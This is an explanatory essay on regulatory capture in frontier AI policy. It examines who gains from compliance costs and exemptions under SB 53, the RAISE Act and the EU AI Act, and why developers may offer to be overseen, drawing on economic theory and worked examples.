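# Regulatory capture in AI policy: why developers propose oversight, and how to judge frameworks, audits and boards

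## What regulatory capture is and how it is proved

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry uses its influence to bend public oversight towards its own interests. Scholars have written about it since the 1950s, mostly in relation to railways, airlines, banks and broadcasters. In 2026 the term became central to the argument over artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, were asking governments to regulate them, and critics replied that the companies wanted rules that would benefit themselves.

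On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer and that governments make this compulsory. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its direction, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Amodei had noted in the essay that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation had already drawn the same accusation.

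The exchange happened again on 30 November. Amodei now wanted a law that would let government block training or releases, and OpenAI's founders argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks again called this "regulatory capture", arguing this time that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules. Some people who want AI regulated are suspicious too. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company was proposing to slow a race it was winning.

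A developer can sincerely want oversight and also profit from it, so neither the request nor the accusation settles much.

### Three accounts of how capture happens

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described how regulatory commissions change as they age. A public campaign against some abuse creates a commission, which starts out with zeal. Then the public and the legislature lose interest, while the industry continues to deal with the commission every day. An old commission relies on the companies for information and political support, and comes to see its job as keeping the industry healthy.

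Bernstein was partly inspired by a letter from 1892. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further towards the railways' view as it aged. Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it records only what one interested observer predicted, so it is not evidence of what the commission later did.

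The economist George Stigler argued that regulation usually serves industry from the start. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he concluded that, as a rule, it is "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In his account, industries buy regulation from politicians, who need votes and money. In return, the government does things for an industry that no company can do for itself, such as keeping newcomers out or holding prices up. The gains go to a few companies with a great deal at stake, while the costs are spread across millions of consumers who each lose too little to organise. Stigler's examples included occupational licensing and state weight limits on trucks, which competed with the railways.

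Taken literally, Stigler's account predicts that an industry gets everything it wants, and industries often don't. Sam Peltzman's "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976) explained why. Suppose a regulator sets a price p and wants as much political support, M, as possible. Support falls when the price rises, because consumers resent it, and grows with the industry's profit, π, which itself depends on the price: π = f(p). At the best price for the regulator, the support lost through a slightly higher price equals the support gained through the extra profit:

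−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) · f′(p)

The left side and ∂M/∂π are both positive, so f′(p) must be positive too. Profit is therefore still rising at the chosen price, which is below the price a monopolist would pick, and both the industry and consumers get some benefit. This makes it harder to judge a rule by who benefits, because the industry may have influenced a rule that really helps the public, and may gain from a rule without having got its way.

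### The standard of proof

Stigler's method was also influential, and it was to infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss think this method has done a lot of damage. They cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost sure to find some. Their example is a US workplace standard for cotton dust. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking or public support would also have kept the standard in place.

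Carpenter and Moss count something as capture only if the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture then has three things to show, in this order:

1. **What the public interest required.** The claimant has to commit to an account of it, and in a form that other people could show to be mistaken.
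2. **That policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.** This needs a baseline, for instance the aim written into the statute, or an earlier draft.
3. **That the industry meant to cause the move and acted on it.** Its efforts must have been effective enough to explain plausibly an appreciable part of the shift. A motive alone does not count.

Even the first step is difficult for AI. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but agreement on the other goals dropped off quickly.

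Hardly any case passes all three steps. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct US agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. A Justice Department official told the Senate in 1975 that regulators in general, including the Board, had used their discretion to favour the companies they regulated. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find the third step hard to prove. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in The New Rambler, calls their definition exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss concede that it may miss real cases, but they accept this because they believe false diagnoses are far more common.

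A legislator's adviser can't wait for a historian's proof, and Carpenter and Moss grant that practical judgements will nearly always rest on inconclusive data. The three steps still help to sort the arguments. Sacks's point about fixed costs concerns who would gain, not what the public interest requires. Congress has not enacted Amodei's plan, so there is no shift in policy to measure yet. The dare in September came closer to a test of intent, because it would have let observers compare the companies' words with their conduct. But it was a weak test, since a company may refuse to slow down alone simply because its rivals would not follow.

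Some writers use a looser standard. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* defines "corporate capture" as a process by which public bodies come to act for corporations rather than people, and does not mention intent. A case that meets this definition may fail Carpenter and Moss's third step.

### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Capture comes in degrees, and the right remedy depends on the degree. Carpenter and Moss call it *strong* when the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency. An example would be a rule that shut every newcomer out of a market and left consumers worse off on balance. Capture is *weak* when industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule but the public still gains from having it. The distinction depends on the result for the public, so a regulator who cared only about pleasing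 the industry could still produce a weakly captured rule. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter say that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer, though they base this on judgement rather than a count of cases.

If Carpenter and Moss are right, evidence of industry influence is usually a reason to repair a rule. Dickinson instead lists the risk of capture among the reasons for legislatures to hold back on AI and let courts apply general law. Carpenter and Moss distrust the inference that if regulation is captured, we are better off without it, which they trace to Stigler. But Dickinson's case also rests on other grounds, chiefly that lawmakers cannot foresee where a fast-moving technology will go.

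Stigler worried about industries that acquire rules. Carpenter and Moss add *corrosive* capture, in which companies get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed against the public interest. They think most of the alarm in recent decades has been about this kind. One of their examples is federal override, in which federal laws displace state ones. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two US banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and federal savings institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss also suggest that corrosive capture may be easier to organise because lower regulatory costs can please a whole industry, whereas a barrier to entry helps some companies and hurts others.

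Sacks makes the older complaint about AI, that rules will keep small companies out. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared instead that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. A weak rule can be worse than no rule. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which one company develops a base model and another adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets a badly designed minimum for safety spending, the developer can cut its own effort and rely on what the law requires of the adapter, and overall safety falls. The model does not address why the rule is badly designed. If companies had deliberately brought it about, that would be corrosive capture of the strong kind, and the remedy would be a better rule, since deregulation would give the companies more of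 what they wanted.

### Capture without corruption

Companies can capture an agency without bribing it, most simply through the information they give it. An agency that has to write rules for a technology it does not understand must ask people who do, and many of them work for the companies concerned. Even without lying, those companies can then decide which facts the agency sees and which problems look urgent.

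A second route is what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials who deal with the same industry for years, respect its leading figures and share their backgrounds may begin to think as the industry does, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard here as to other forms of capture. A change in prevailing opinion counts only if it harms the public and companies deliberately worked to produce it for their own benefit.

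Staff also move between regulator and industry, through the "revolving door". An official who hopes for a job with a regulated company has a reason to be lenient with it, and one who came from such a company brings its assumptions. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and later left to become a vice-president at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in that case but unproven.

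Close contact between regulators and industry can also be useful. Reiss (2014) argues that using the word "capture" prejudges any such relationship as bad and so obscures what it can contribute. Wei and colleagues also consider some industry participation desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical knowledge. Most of their interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's, which would let them see things that outsiders can't but would also put them in daily contact with the people they judge.

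### Why AI is thought to be prone to it

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that few authors have described the problem in detail. Researchers, politicians and the public all support safety rules, and Metcalf worries that powerful organisations will use this broad support to enrich themselves unjustly through the rules. The Longterm Wiki's summary of the article attributes the risk to the technology's complexity, the high stakes, and the concentration of power in a few large companies. Complexity makes regulators depend on the companies' knowledge, and concentration eases Stigler's problem of organising. High stakes make even a badly drafted rule hard to oppose.

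This is a reason for caution because it shows motive and opportunity, but Carpenter and Moss would still require evidence that policy shifted and that the companies helped cause the shift. The same conditions could also help a company that wants weak rules, since a regulator that lacks expertise is less likely to notice what a draft leaves out.

### Who oversees frontier developers in December 2026

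AI companies in the United States largely oversee themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Görgen (2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*), the Accord names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. VandeHei and Allen found that by early December, the calls for oversight that began in September had led to no new laws and no real enforcement.

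Some public oversight exists despite this gap. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and the European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Government AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced models. Anthropic has also committed to admitting embedded evaluators, whether or not a law requires it.

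### The order of questions

Someone judging a new proposal can take the questions roughly in the order in which evidence turns up. Before there is a text, they can work out who would gain from the rule, why a developer would offer to accept it, and how similar arrangements turned out in other industries. Once there is a draft, they can trace who shaped the wording and read what it obliges anyone to do. They can then ask whether the people who are supposed to do the checking (auditors, a government institute or a company's own board) could find a failure and make it known. They have to wait until the rule has been in force for a while to see whether a company changed its conduct or just its paperwork. The choice of safeguards depends on which of these answers came out badly.

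## Working out who gains from a costly rule

Sacks's point about fixed costs implies that regulation would help large AI laboratories at the expense of small companies. Economists have studied this effect for decades, and it sometimes occurs. Whether a particular rule has this effect depends mainly on how the cost of complying varies with a company's size and on which companies are exempt.

### How a rule that costs money can pay

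A company can gain from a rule that raises its costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, call it a common error to assume that companies oppose any rule that raises their costs. That assumption considers only the rule's direct effect, the cost to each company alone. A rule that costs some competitors more than others also has an indirect effect, the advantage that the less burdened companies gain over their rivals, which can exceed their own added costs. The burden may be unequal because compliance costs some companies less per unit, or because inspectors enforce the rule more strictly against some companies.

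Supporting a rule for this reason is one way of raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The large company loses money faster than its victims because it sells more. Raising rivals' costs does not require selling at a loss. Competitors with higher costs soon cut their output, so the dominant company can raise its price or take more of the market straight away, even if no competitor closes. Salop and Scheffman mention that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company that wanted it.

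Their model has one dominant company that sets the price and many small ones that follow it. The dominant company sells what the small ones leave over:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here x is its output, D(p) is total demand at price p, and S is what the small companies supply, which depends on the price and on the strength, a, of the cost-raising measure. The measure pays if, at the dominant company's original output, the price rises by more than its own average cost, or Δp > ΔA. The size of the price rise depends on how much the measure adds to the rivals' marginal cost, ΔR, meaning the cost of producing one more unit. For small changes, the model gives

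Δp = ΔR / [1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ)]

where ε measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, εₛ how strongly the small companies' output responds to price, and σ is the dominant company's market share. Suppose σ is 0.8, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. The expression in square brackets is then 3.5, so a rule that adds $7 to the rivals' marginal cost raises the price by $2. The dominant company gains if its own average cost goes up by less than $2. If buyers can easily go without the product, ε is large, the price hardly moves and the strategy fails. It also yields little to a company that already has nearly the whole market.

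One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is an industry-wide wage agreement. In Oliver Williamson's analysis of a US mining case, such an agreement hurt small producers, who relied on labour, more than large ones, who relied on machines. A company's wage bill rises with its output, and Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on such costs. Many of the costs in AI regulation are closer to fixed, because a company has to write a safety framework and employ people to maintain it however much it sells. A fixed cost does not make the next unit more expensive to produce, so it gives a competitor no reason to cut output. It helps the dominant company only if it makes some competitor's whole business unprofitable or deters a newcomer from starting.

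### A worked example

In a hypothetical market with $10bn of annual sales, one incumbent has 80% of the sales and ten entrants have 2% each. Each company keeps 10% of its sales as profit. A new rule costs every company $30m a year, which is 15% of an entrant's sales and less than 0.5% of the incumbent's.

| | Incumbent's annual profit | Each entrant's annual profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | $800m | $20m |
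| Rule in force, nobody has left yet | $770m | −$10m |
| Entrants leave, incumbent wins half their sales | $870m | none |
| Same rule, companies with sales under $500m exempt | $770m | $20m |

The entrants had combined sales of $2bn. The incumbent wins half of that and, at a 10% margin, earns another $100m, which leaves it $70m better off after paying for its own compliance. It would break even with only 15% of the entrants' sales. Each departure brings it $10m, so it comes out ahead once four of the ten entrants leave. The example holds prices and margins constant, which probably understates the gain, since a company with no competitors left can charge more. But customers might turn to foreign suppliers or stop buying, and then the incumbent would win less than half of the entrants' sales.

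The exemption reverses the result. The incumbent has the same duties at the same cost, but it now loses $30m a year. If it still supports the rule, it must have another reason, such as heading off a stricter law or believing the rule is right. An exemption threshold therefore deserves attention before almost anything else in a draft.

Exemptions can also discourage growth. An entrant with just under $500m of sales earns almost $50m. Once its sales pass $500m, it owes the $30m and has to reach $800m of sales before it earns $50m again. Some companies in that position will stop growing or sell themselves to the incumbent. A legislator can weaken that incentive by phasing the duties in as sales rise.

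### Moral and commercial supporters

A company that wants a rule to burden its rivals can't easily admit it, so it benefits from allies who have a better reason to support the rule. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described such alliances in a short essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which drew on his own time in government. He had joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and occasionally feared that the economists would get rid of them.

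Yandle's name for the pattern comes from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competition. Regulators were content too, since a uniform closing day is easy to administer. Yandle thought such efforts succeed best where there is a real public concern to address.

In AI policy, people worried about catastrophic accidents and companies with something to sell may well support the same bill. Yandle's theory helps explain how such a bill could pass, but it can't show whether the bill is any good. The Baptists in his example got the bars closed, and a safety rule that prevents accidents likewise does so whoever lobbied for it. The commercial interest is a reason to look harder at the details that decide who can stay in the market.

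### What happened after earlier rules

The evidence that regulation helps large companies is more mixed than the theory suggests. Bartel and Thomas tested their argument on US manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. They measured the burden of regulation by penalties for unsafe workplaces and spending on pollution control, and estimated how profits and wages changed with it. Profits fell in the average industry but rose in industries with the most unionised workers and in those concentrated in the northern and midwestern states, apparently because the rules burdened competitors elsewhere more. The effect of size on profits was weak, and the estimated effect of regulation was negative even in the industries with the largest plants. Wages rose in those industries, and Bartel and Thomas trust their wage data more than their profit data. The data cover whole industries, so they can't show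 whether one company gained at a particular rival's expense.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how websites changed their suppliers after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. They loaded more than 27,000 websites repeatedly during 2018 while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which outside companies supplied each site with advertising, hosting, audience measurement and similar services. A week after the law took effect, the average site used about 15% fewer of these suppliers and tended to keep the big ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, rose by 17% overall and by 25% in advertising. It fell by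 6% when Google and Facebook were left out of the calculation.

Google and Facebook gained share in a market that had shrunk, so their larger share didn't mean they had more business. In advertising, the average number of suppliers per site fell from 4.39 to 3.33, while the two largest suppliers' share of all connections to sites rose from 18.7% to 21.7%. Together, these figures imply that the top two lost about 12% of their connections, while the category as a whole lost 24%. The incumbent in the worked example gains because it takes over business that the entrants leave behind. The leading advertising suppliers had not done this in the first week after the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices, so it is unclear how profits changed.

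The effect also faded. By the end of 2018, overall market concentration had returned to its earlier level, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues rely mainly on the short-run figures because the industry was changing quickly anyway and they had no clean control group. They also found few signs of enforcement. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

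Large suppliers gained in that study because of customers' choices. Websites may have preferred them because they seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. An exemption for small companies does not remove this advantage and might increase it. A bank choosing an AI model, for instance, could decide that a developer with a published safety framework is a safer choice than a small developer exempt from publishing one.

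Some estimates of the GDPR's effects are much larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and cut new arrivals by 47%. Most of the apps that left had few users, so losing them did little harm. Janßen and colleagues were more concerned about the apps that never appeared, since developers can't tell in advance which will succeed. They estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

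Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had been clearing out its store at the same time. Google had announced newer technical requirements for apps in December 2017, and it then removed old apps that did not meet them. Apple's store, to which the GDPR applied equally, had no comparable drop. Both facts seriously weaken the claim about exits. The claim about new apps is stronger, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry roughly halved in Apple's store as well. Neither result shows that large developers gained, because the study counts apps and does not measure their developers' market shares.

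The broadest evidence, which covers all regulation, comes from *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023). The paper combines descriptions of 19,636 work tasks with a survey of about 1.2 million US workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to calculate how much of each company's wage bill went on complying with rules. By its strictest measure, the average was 1.34%. This share rises with company size up to about 500 employees and then declines, whereas it would fall steadily if compliance costs were fixed. Mid-sized companies spend a share 47% greater than the smallest companies do, and 18% greater than the largest. These figures imply that the largest companies spend a share about a quarter greater than the smallest.

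Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rising part of the curve to exemptions for small businesses, and part of the decline to large companies being able to assign compliance work to specialists. They found no sign that uneven enforcement mattered. This suggests that the most disadvantaged company would be one that has outgrown the exemptions but can't yet spread the cost, and that is often the company best placed to challenge an incumbent. The study leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which may stop newcomers from starting at all. It is therefore good evidence against the idea that small companies always pay proportionally more, but weaker evidence about barriers to entry.

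### Whom the AI laws cover

Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology entrench incumbents. The three best-known laws on frontier AI would have this effect only if they imposed heavy costs on smaller developers, and two of them exempt those developers from most duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that laws in other fields often use thresholds to exempt smaller businesses, as in US labour law, where a business with sales under $500,000 can be exempt from record-keeping duties.

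| Law | Training computation | Annual revenue | Position of a smaller developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ operations | more than $500m, counting affiliates | Above the computing line, it must still publish basic information on new models and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | more than 10²⁶ operations | more than $500m | Largely outside the law |
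| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" duties | more than 10²⁵ operations | none | Covered if its model crosses the computing line |

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's will apply from the start of 2027. Both impose their full duties on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. California counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. Neither state law covers a start-up that only builds a product on one of these companies' models, because it has not trained a frontier model. The European law also sets lighter duties for general-purpose models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, chiefly documentation and a summary of the training data.

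The published estimates of compliance costs are for the EU AI Act, and they are a poor fit for frontier developers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some types of AI system and up to 17% of a system's total cost. The second comes from a 2021 study, written before the Act contained any duties for general-purpose models. Still, the estimates give a rough sense of scale. For a developer with $500m of annual revenue, €400,000 is about 0.1% of that revenue. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that cost more than $100m to train, and 17% of $100m is $17m. Even the higher figure is unlikely to drive out a company that can spend $100m on a single training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also argues that compliance would be a small part of the cost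 of frontier development.

On this evidence, Sacks's point about fixed costs does not fit SB 53 or the RAISE Act well. The companies subject to the full duties can afford to comply, and most of those that might struggle are exempt. These laws look like the last row of the worked example's table, where the incumbent pays the cost of the rule and the entrants stay in the market.

The European threshold is more likely to cause trouble over time because it is fixed, while the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace, the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds equals about 20 months of growth. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller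 firms that may not be able to comply. Regulators could raise the threshold as training computation grows, or add a revenue test as California did.

Computing thresholds can also miss models that ought to be covered. Ball notes that some thresholds would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training. A developer might stay below a threshold by training a small model on a larger one's output, and regulators have no independent way to check the computing figures that companies report. Ball would rather regulate companies than models. A revenue test partly does this, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell would be exempt from most of SB 53, however capable its models were.

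The fixed-cost argument is stronger against a licence. If a developer needs permission to train or release a model, the main burden is delay and the risk of refusal, which none of the published estimates includes. A start-up with a single model earns nothing while it waits, unlike a company with products already on sale. Amodei's November proposal, which would let government block training or releases, could have this effect. That would depend largely on whether the power applied only to models too expensive for most newcomers to build anyway.

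### Open-weight developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download the model and run or alter it. A rule can be hard for these developers whatever their size, so they need separate analysis. Meta, for example, is one of the largest technology companies, and it released the weights of its Llama models.

A duty to publish a safety framework costs an open-weight developer about as much as anyone else, but a duty to watch for misuse is one it usually can't meet. It has given its model away, so it usually can't see what users ask for or cut them off, as a company that runs its model on its own servers can. Ball adds that people who hold the weights can strip out built-in safeguards, often with very little computation. A law that made developers guarantee such safeguards would therefore rule out open release, however much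 they spent. Companies that sell access to closed models would lose a competitor whose product is free to download, which could be worth far more to them than the modest estimated cost of compliance.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but it mainly requires developers to assess, publish and report, which open-weight developers can do. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they are classed as posing a systemic risk.

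Rules that burden open release can have a safety rationale even when they favour closed developers. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, which makes compliance impossible and also worries safety advocates. In 2025 Ball judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the extra risk, but that this might change. Readers can judge a draft rule by whether it ties its restriction to a danger that someone has measured in the models concerned. A rule that restricts open release in general benefits closed developers whether or not it benefits the public.

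### Why a company may prefer duties it can interpret

Incumbents also care about what kind of duty a rule imposes. A process duty requires a company to follow certain steps, such as assessing its models' risks and describing how it manages them. A performance limit sets a result that the model must meet, such as a maximum rate at which it gives working help with a dangerous task in a standard test. Existing AI law consists almost entirely of process duties. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds.

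For an incumbent, a process duty has a fairly predictable cost, mostly salaries, while a performance limit could stop it from selling a model it has already spent heavily on. The company also has more say in what a process duty means, because it decides what counts as an adequate assessment. Unless a regulator objects, its answer may become the standard for everyone. Ball expects leading developers' practices to serve as a benchmark for the rest of the industry. He means this as an advantage of regulating the frontier first, but it would also let those developers set the benchmark at what they already do.

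The GDPR shows how an industry's interpretation of a rule can displace the rule itself. The law requires people to opt in for their consent to be valid. Johnson and colleagues report that, in the absence of fines, the industry developed its own norms, and most sites that asked for consent offered a choice between "OK" and "More Options", which in practice left users to opt out. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that the EU AI Act's compliance costs and maximum fines, €35m or 7% of global revenue, similarly tempt companies to obey the letter of the law while avoiding as much of its substance as they can. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is lower, at €15m or 3%, but they face the same kind of temptation.

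There can be legitimate reasons to prefer process duties to limits. Tests for dangerous capabilities are still immature, and a limit based on a bad test might block harmless models and let harmful ones through. A regulator that doesn't know where to set a limit may learn more by first making companies explain themselves.

Fixed limits can serve incumbents too. Yandle's oldest example is the London weavers of the thirteenth century, who obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to have the same dimensions as London cloth. The standard left no room for interpretation, and the weavers already met it. An AI developer could similarly propose a limit on a test that its own models pass and its competitors' models fail. An adviser who receives such a proposal should therefore ask for every developer's results on the test, including those of companies too small to have been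 included in the discussions.

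## Working out why a developer offers to be overseen

When a rule exempts small companies, the incumbent in the worked example pays $30m a year and gains no customers, but it may still support the rule. It may fear that the alternative is a stricter law. It may hope that, in return, Congress will override state laws or limit what injured people can sue for. A reputation for safety may help it sell. And the people who run it may believe that AI is dangerous, and that they can't be careful unless their competitors have to be too.

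A company can have several of these motives at once, so an adviser will rarely find a single reason for its offer. But different motives lead companies to ask for different things and to behave differently once legislators introduce a bill.

| Motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a stricter law | Offers appear when a law looks likely and lapse when it doesn't | The company asks legislators to make its own offer compulsory |
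| Federal override | It supports a federal rule only if the rule displaces state laws | It accepts a federal minimum that states may exceed |
| Protection from liability | It wants compliance to count as a defence in court | It accepts that people can still sue a company that complied |
| Public trust | It prefers measures that customers, recruits and investors will notice | It pays for safeguards that nobody outside would hear about |
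| A sincere wish for rules that bind everyone | It makes the same request whether it is ahead or behind, and accepts enforcement against itself | It opposes a specific bill that does what it had asked for in general terms |

Statements alone carry little weight here, because a company with any of these motives would profess the last one.

### Offering something in place of a law

Pre-emptive self-regulation means voluntary measures that make a binding law less likely or weaker. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled it in "Self-Regulation and Social Welfare" (2000), using pollution as their case. The industry first decides how much to clean up on its own. Consumers then decide whether to organise a political campaign, which takes money and effort. If they do, both sides spend resources to influence how strict the law will be. The more the industry has already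 cleaned up, the less consumers stand to gain from a law, so the industry can do just enough to make a campaign not worth the effort. The economists also studied US releases of toxic chemicals and found that companies cut them more where conservation groups had more members, as one would expect if the companies were responding to a political threat.

Whether the public should welcome such an offer depends on what it gives up. Suppose a law that would provide 100 units of protection has a 40% chance of passing, so expected protection is 40. A developer then makes a voluntary offer, and the chance of a law halves to 20%. If the offer provides 15 units whenever the law fails, expected protection falls to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 15 = 32. If it provides 30 units, expected protection rises to 44. In general, the public gains when

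v > (p − q)L / (1 − q)

where v is the protection from the offer, L the protection from the law, and p and q the chances of the law without and with the offer. The break-even point in this example is 25 units.

In the economists' model, consumers would accept a fall in protection from 40 to 32 only if dropping their campaign saved them effort worth at least eight units. Maxwell and his co-authors identify conditions under which self-regulation leaves both sides better off, counting the cost of political campaigning. The result depends on the industry actually making the improvement before anyone decides whether to campaign, and on consumers being able to see what the improvement is worth.

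Voluntary AI commitments fit those assumptions poorly. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment rarely removes it, but a developer can rewrite its safety framework at any time. If it keeps a 30-unit promise only half the time, the promise is worth 15 units and expected protection is back at 32. Outsiders also find it hard to tell a 15-unit offer from a 30-unit one.

The halved chance is also an assumption, and an offer could instead make a law more likely. It may show legislators that a measure is practical, and it gives the company a reason to want its rivals bound too. If a 15-unit offer raised the chance of a law from 40% to 50%, expected protection would be 57.5 units. When Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. A company trying to prevent a law would not normally ask for its own concession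 to become compulsory.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, give reasons to expect a law to become less likely. Their main example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Developers tie these tests to "if-then" commitments to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to rely on, but describe the science of testing as too young to legislate about. Because the science is young, it needs more research, which the companies help to fund, and this research makes the voluntary commitments look more authoritative. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to deprive a wildfire of fuel.

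They can point to the companies' own words. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that testing practices were "nascent" and that public effort should go into maturing them. Amodei argued similarly about SB 1047 in 2024, writing that the young state of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, Anthropic had assured customers that its safety policy would not change how they used its products.

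Yew and Judge establish that the argument was convenient for the companies. They don't claim that the tests are useless or that the stated purposes are false, and they don't show that a legislature held back because of the argument. Testing also really was immature in 2023. A better way to judge motive is to see whether a company changes its request once its reason for waiting has gone.

### Asking for a law in order to keep a promise

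A company can also have a legitimate economic reason to want a binding rule, even one that costs it money. Laufer and colleagues used a model to show that a weak rule on one company can reduce safety, and they also found that a well-placed rule on both companies can leave both richer.

In one of the paper's examples, a developer builds a base model and a specialist adapts it. Revenue equals the safety level of the finished product, and the two companies split it equally. Each company's costs equal the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5 and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. If a law requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, each company adds 0.5 and earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises by a third.

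The companies could not reach that outcome just by promising each other. Once the developer has added its 0.5, the specialist does best by adding only 0.25. The specialist then earns 0.3125 and the developer is left with 0.125, less than it had at the start. The developer expects this, so it doesn't invest. A law removes the specialist's temptation to add less, and Laufer and colleagues conclude that rational companies in this position would seek regulation.

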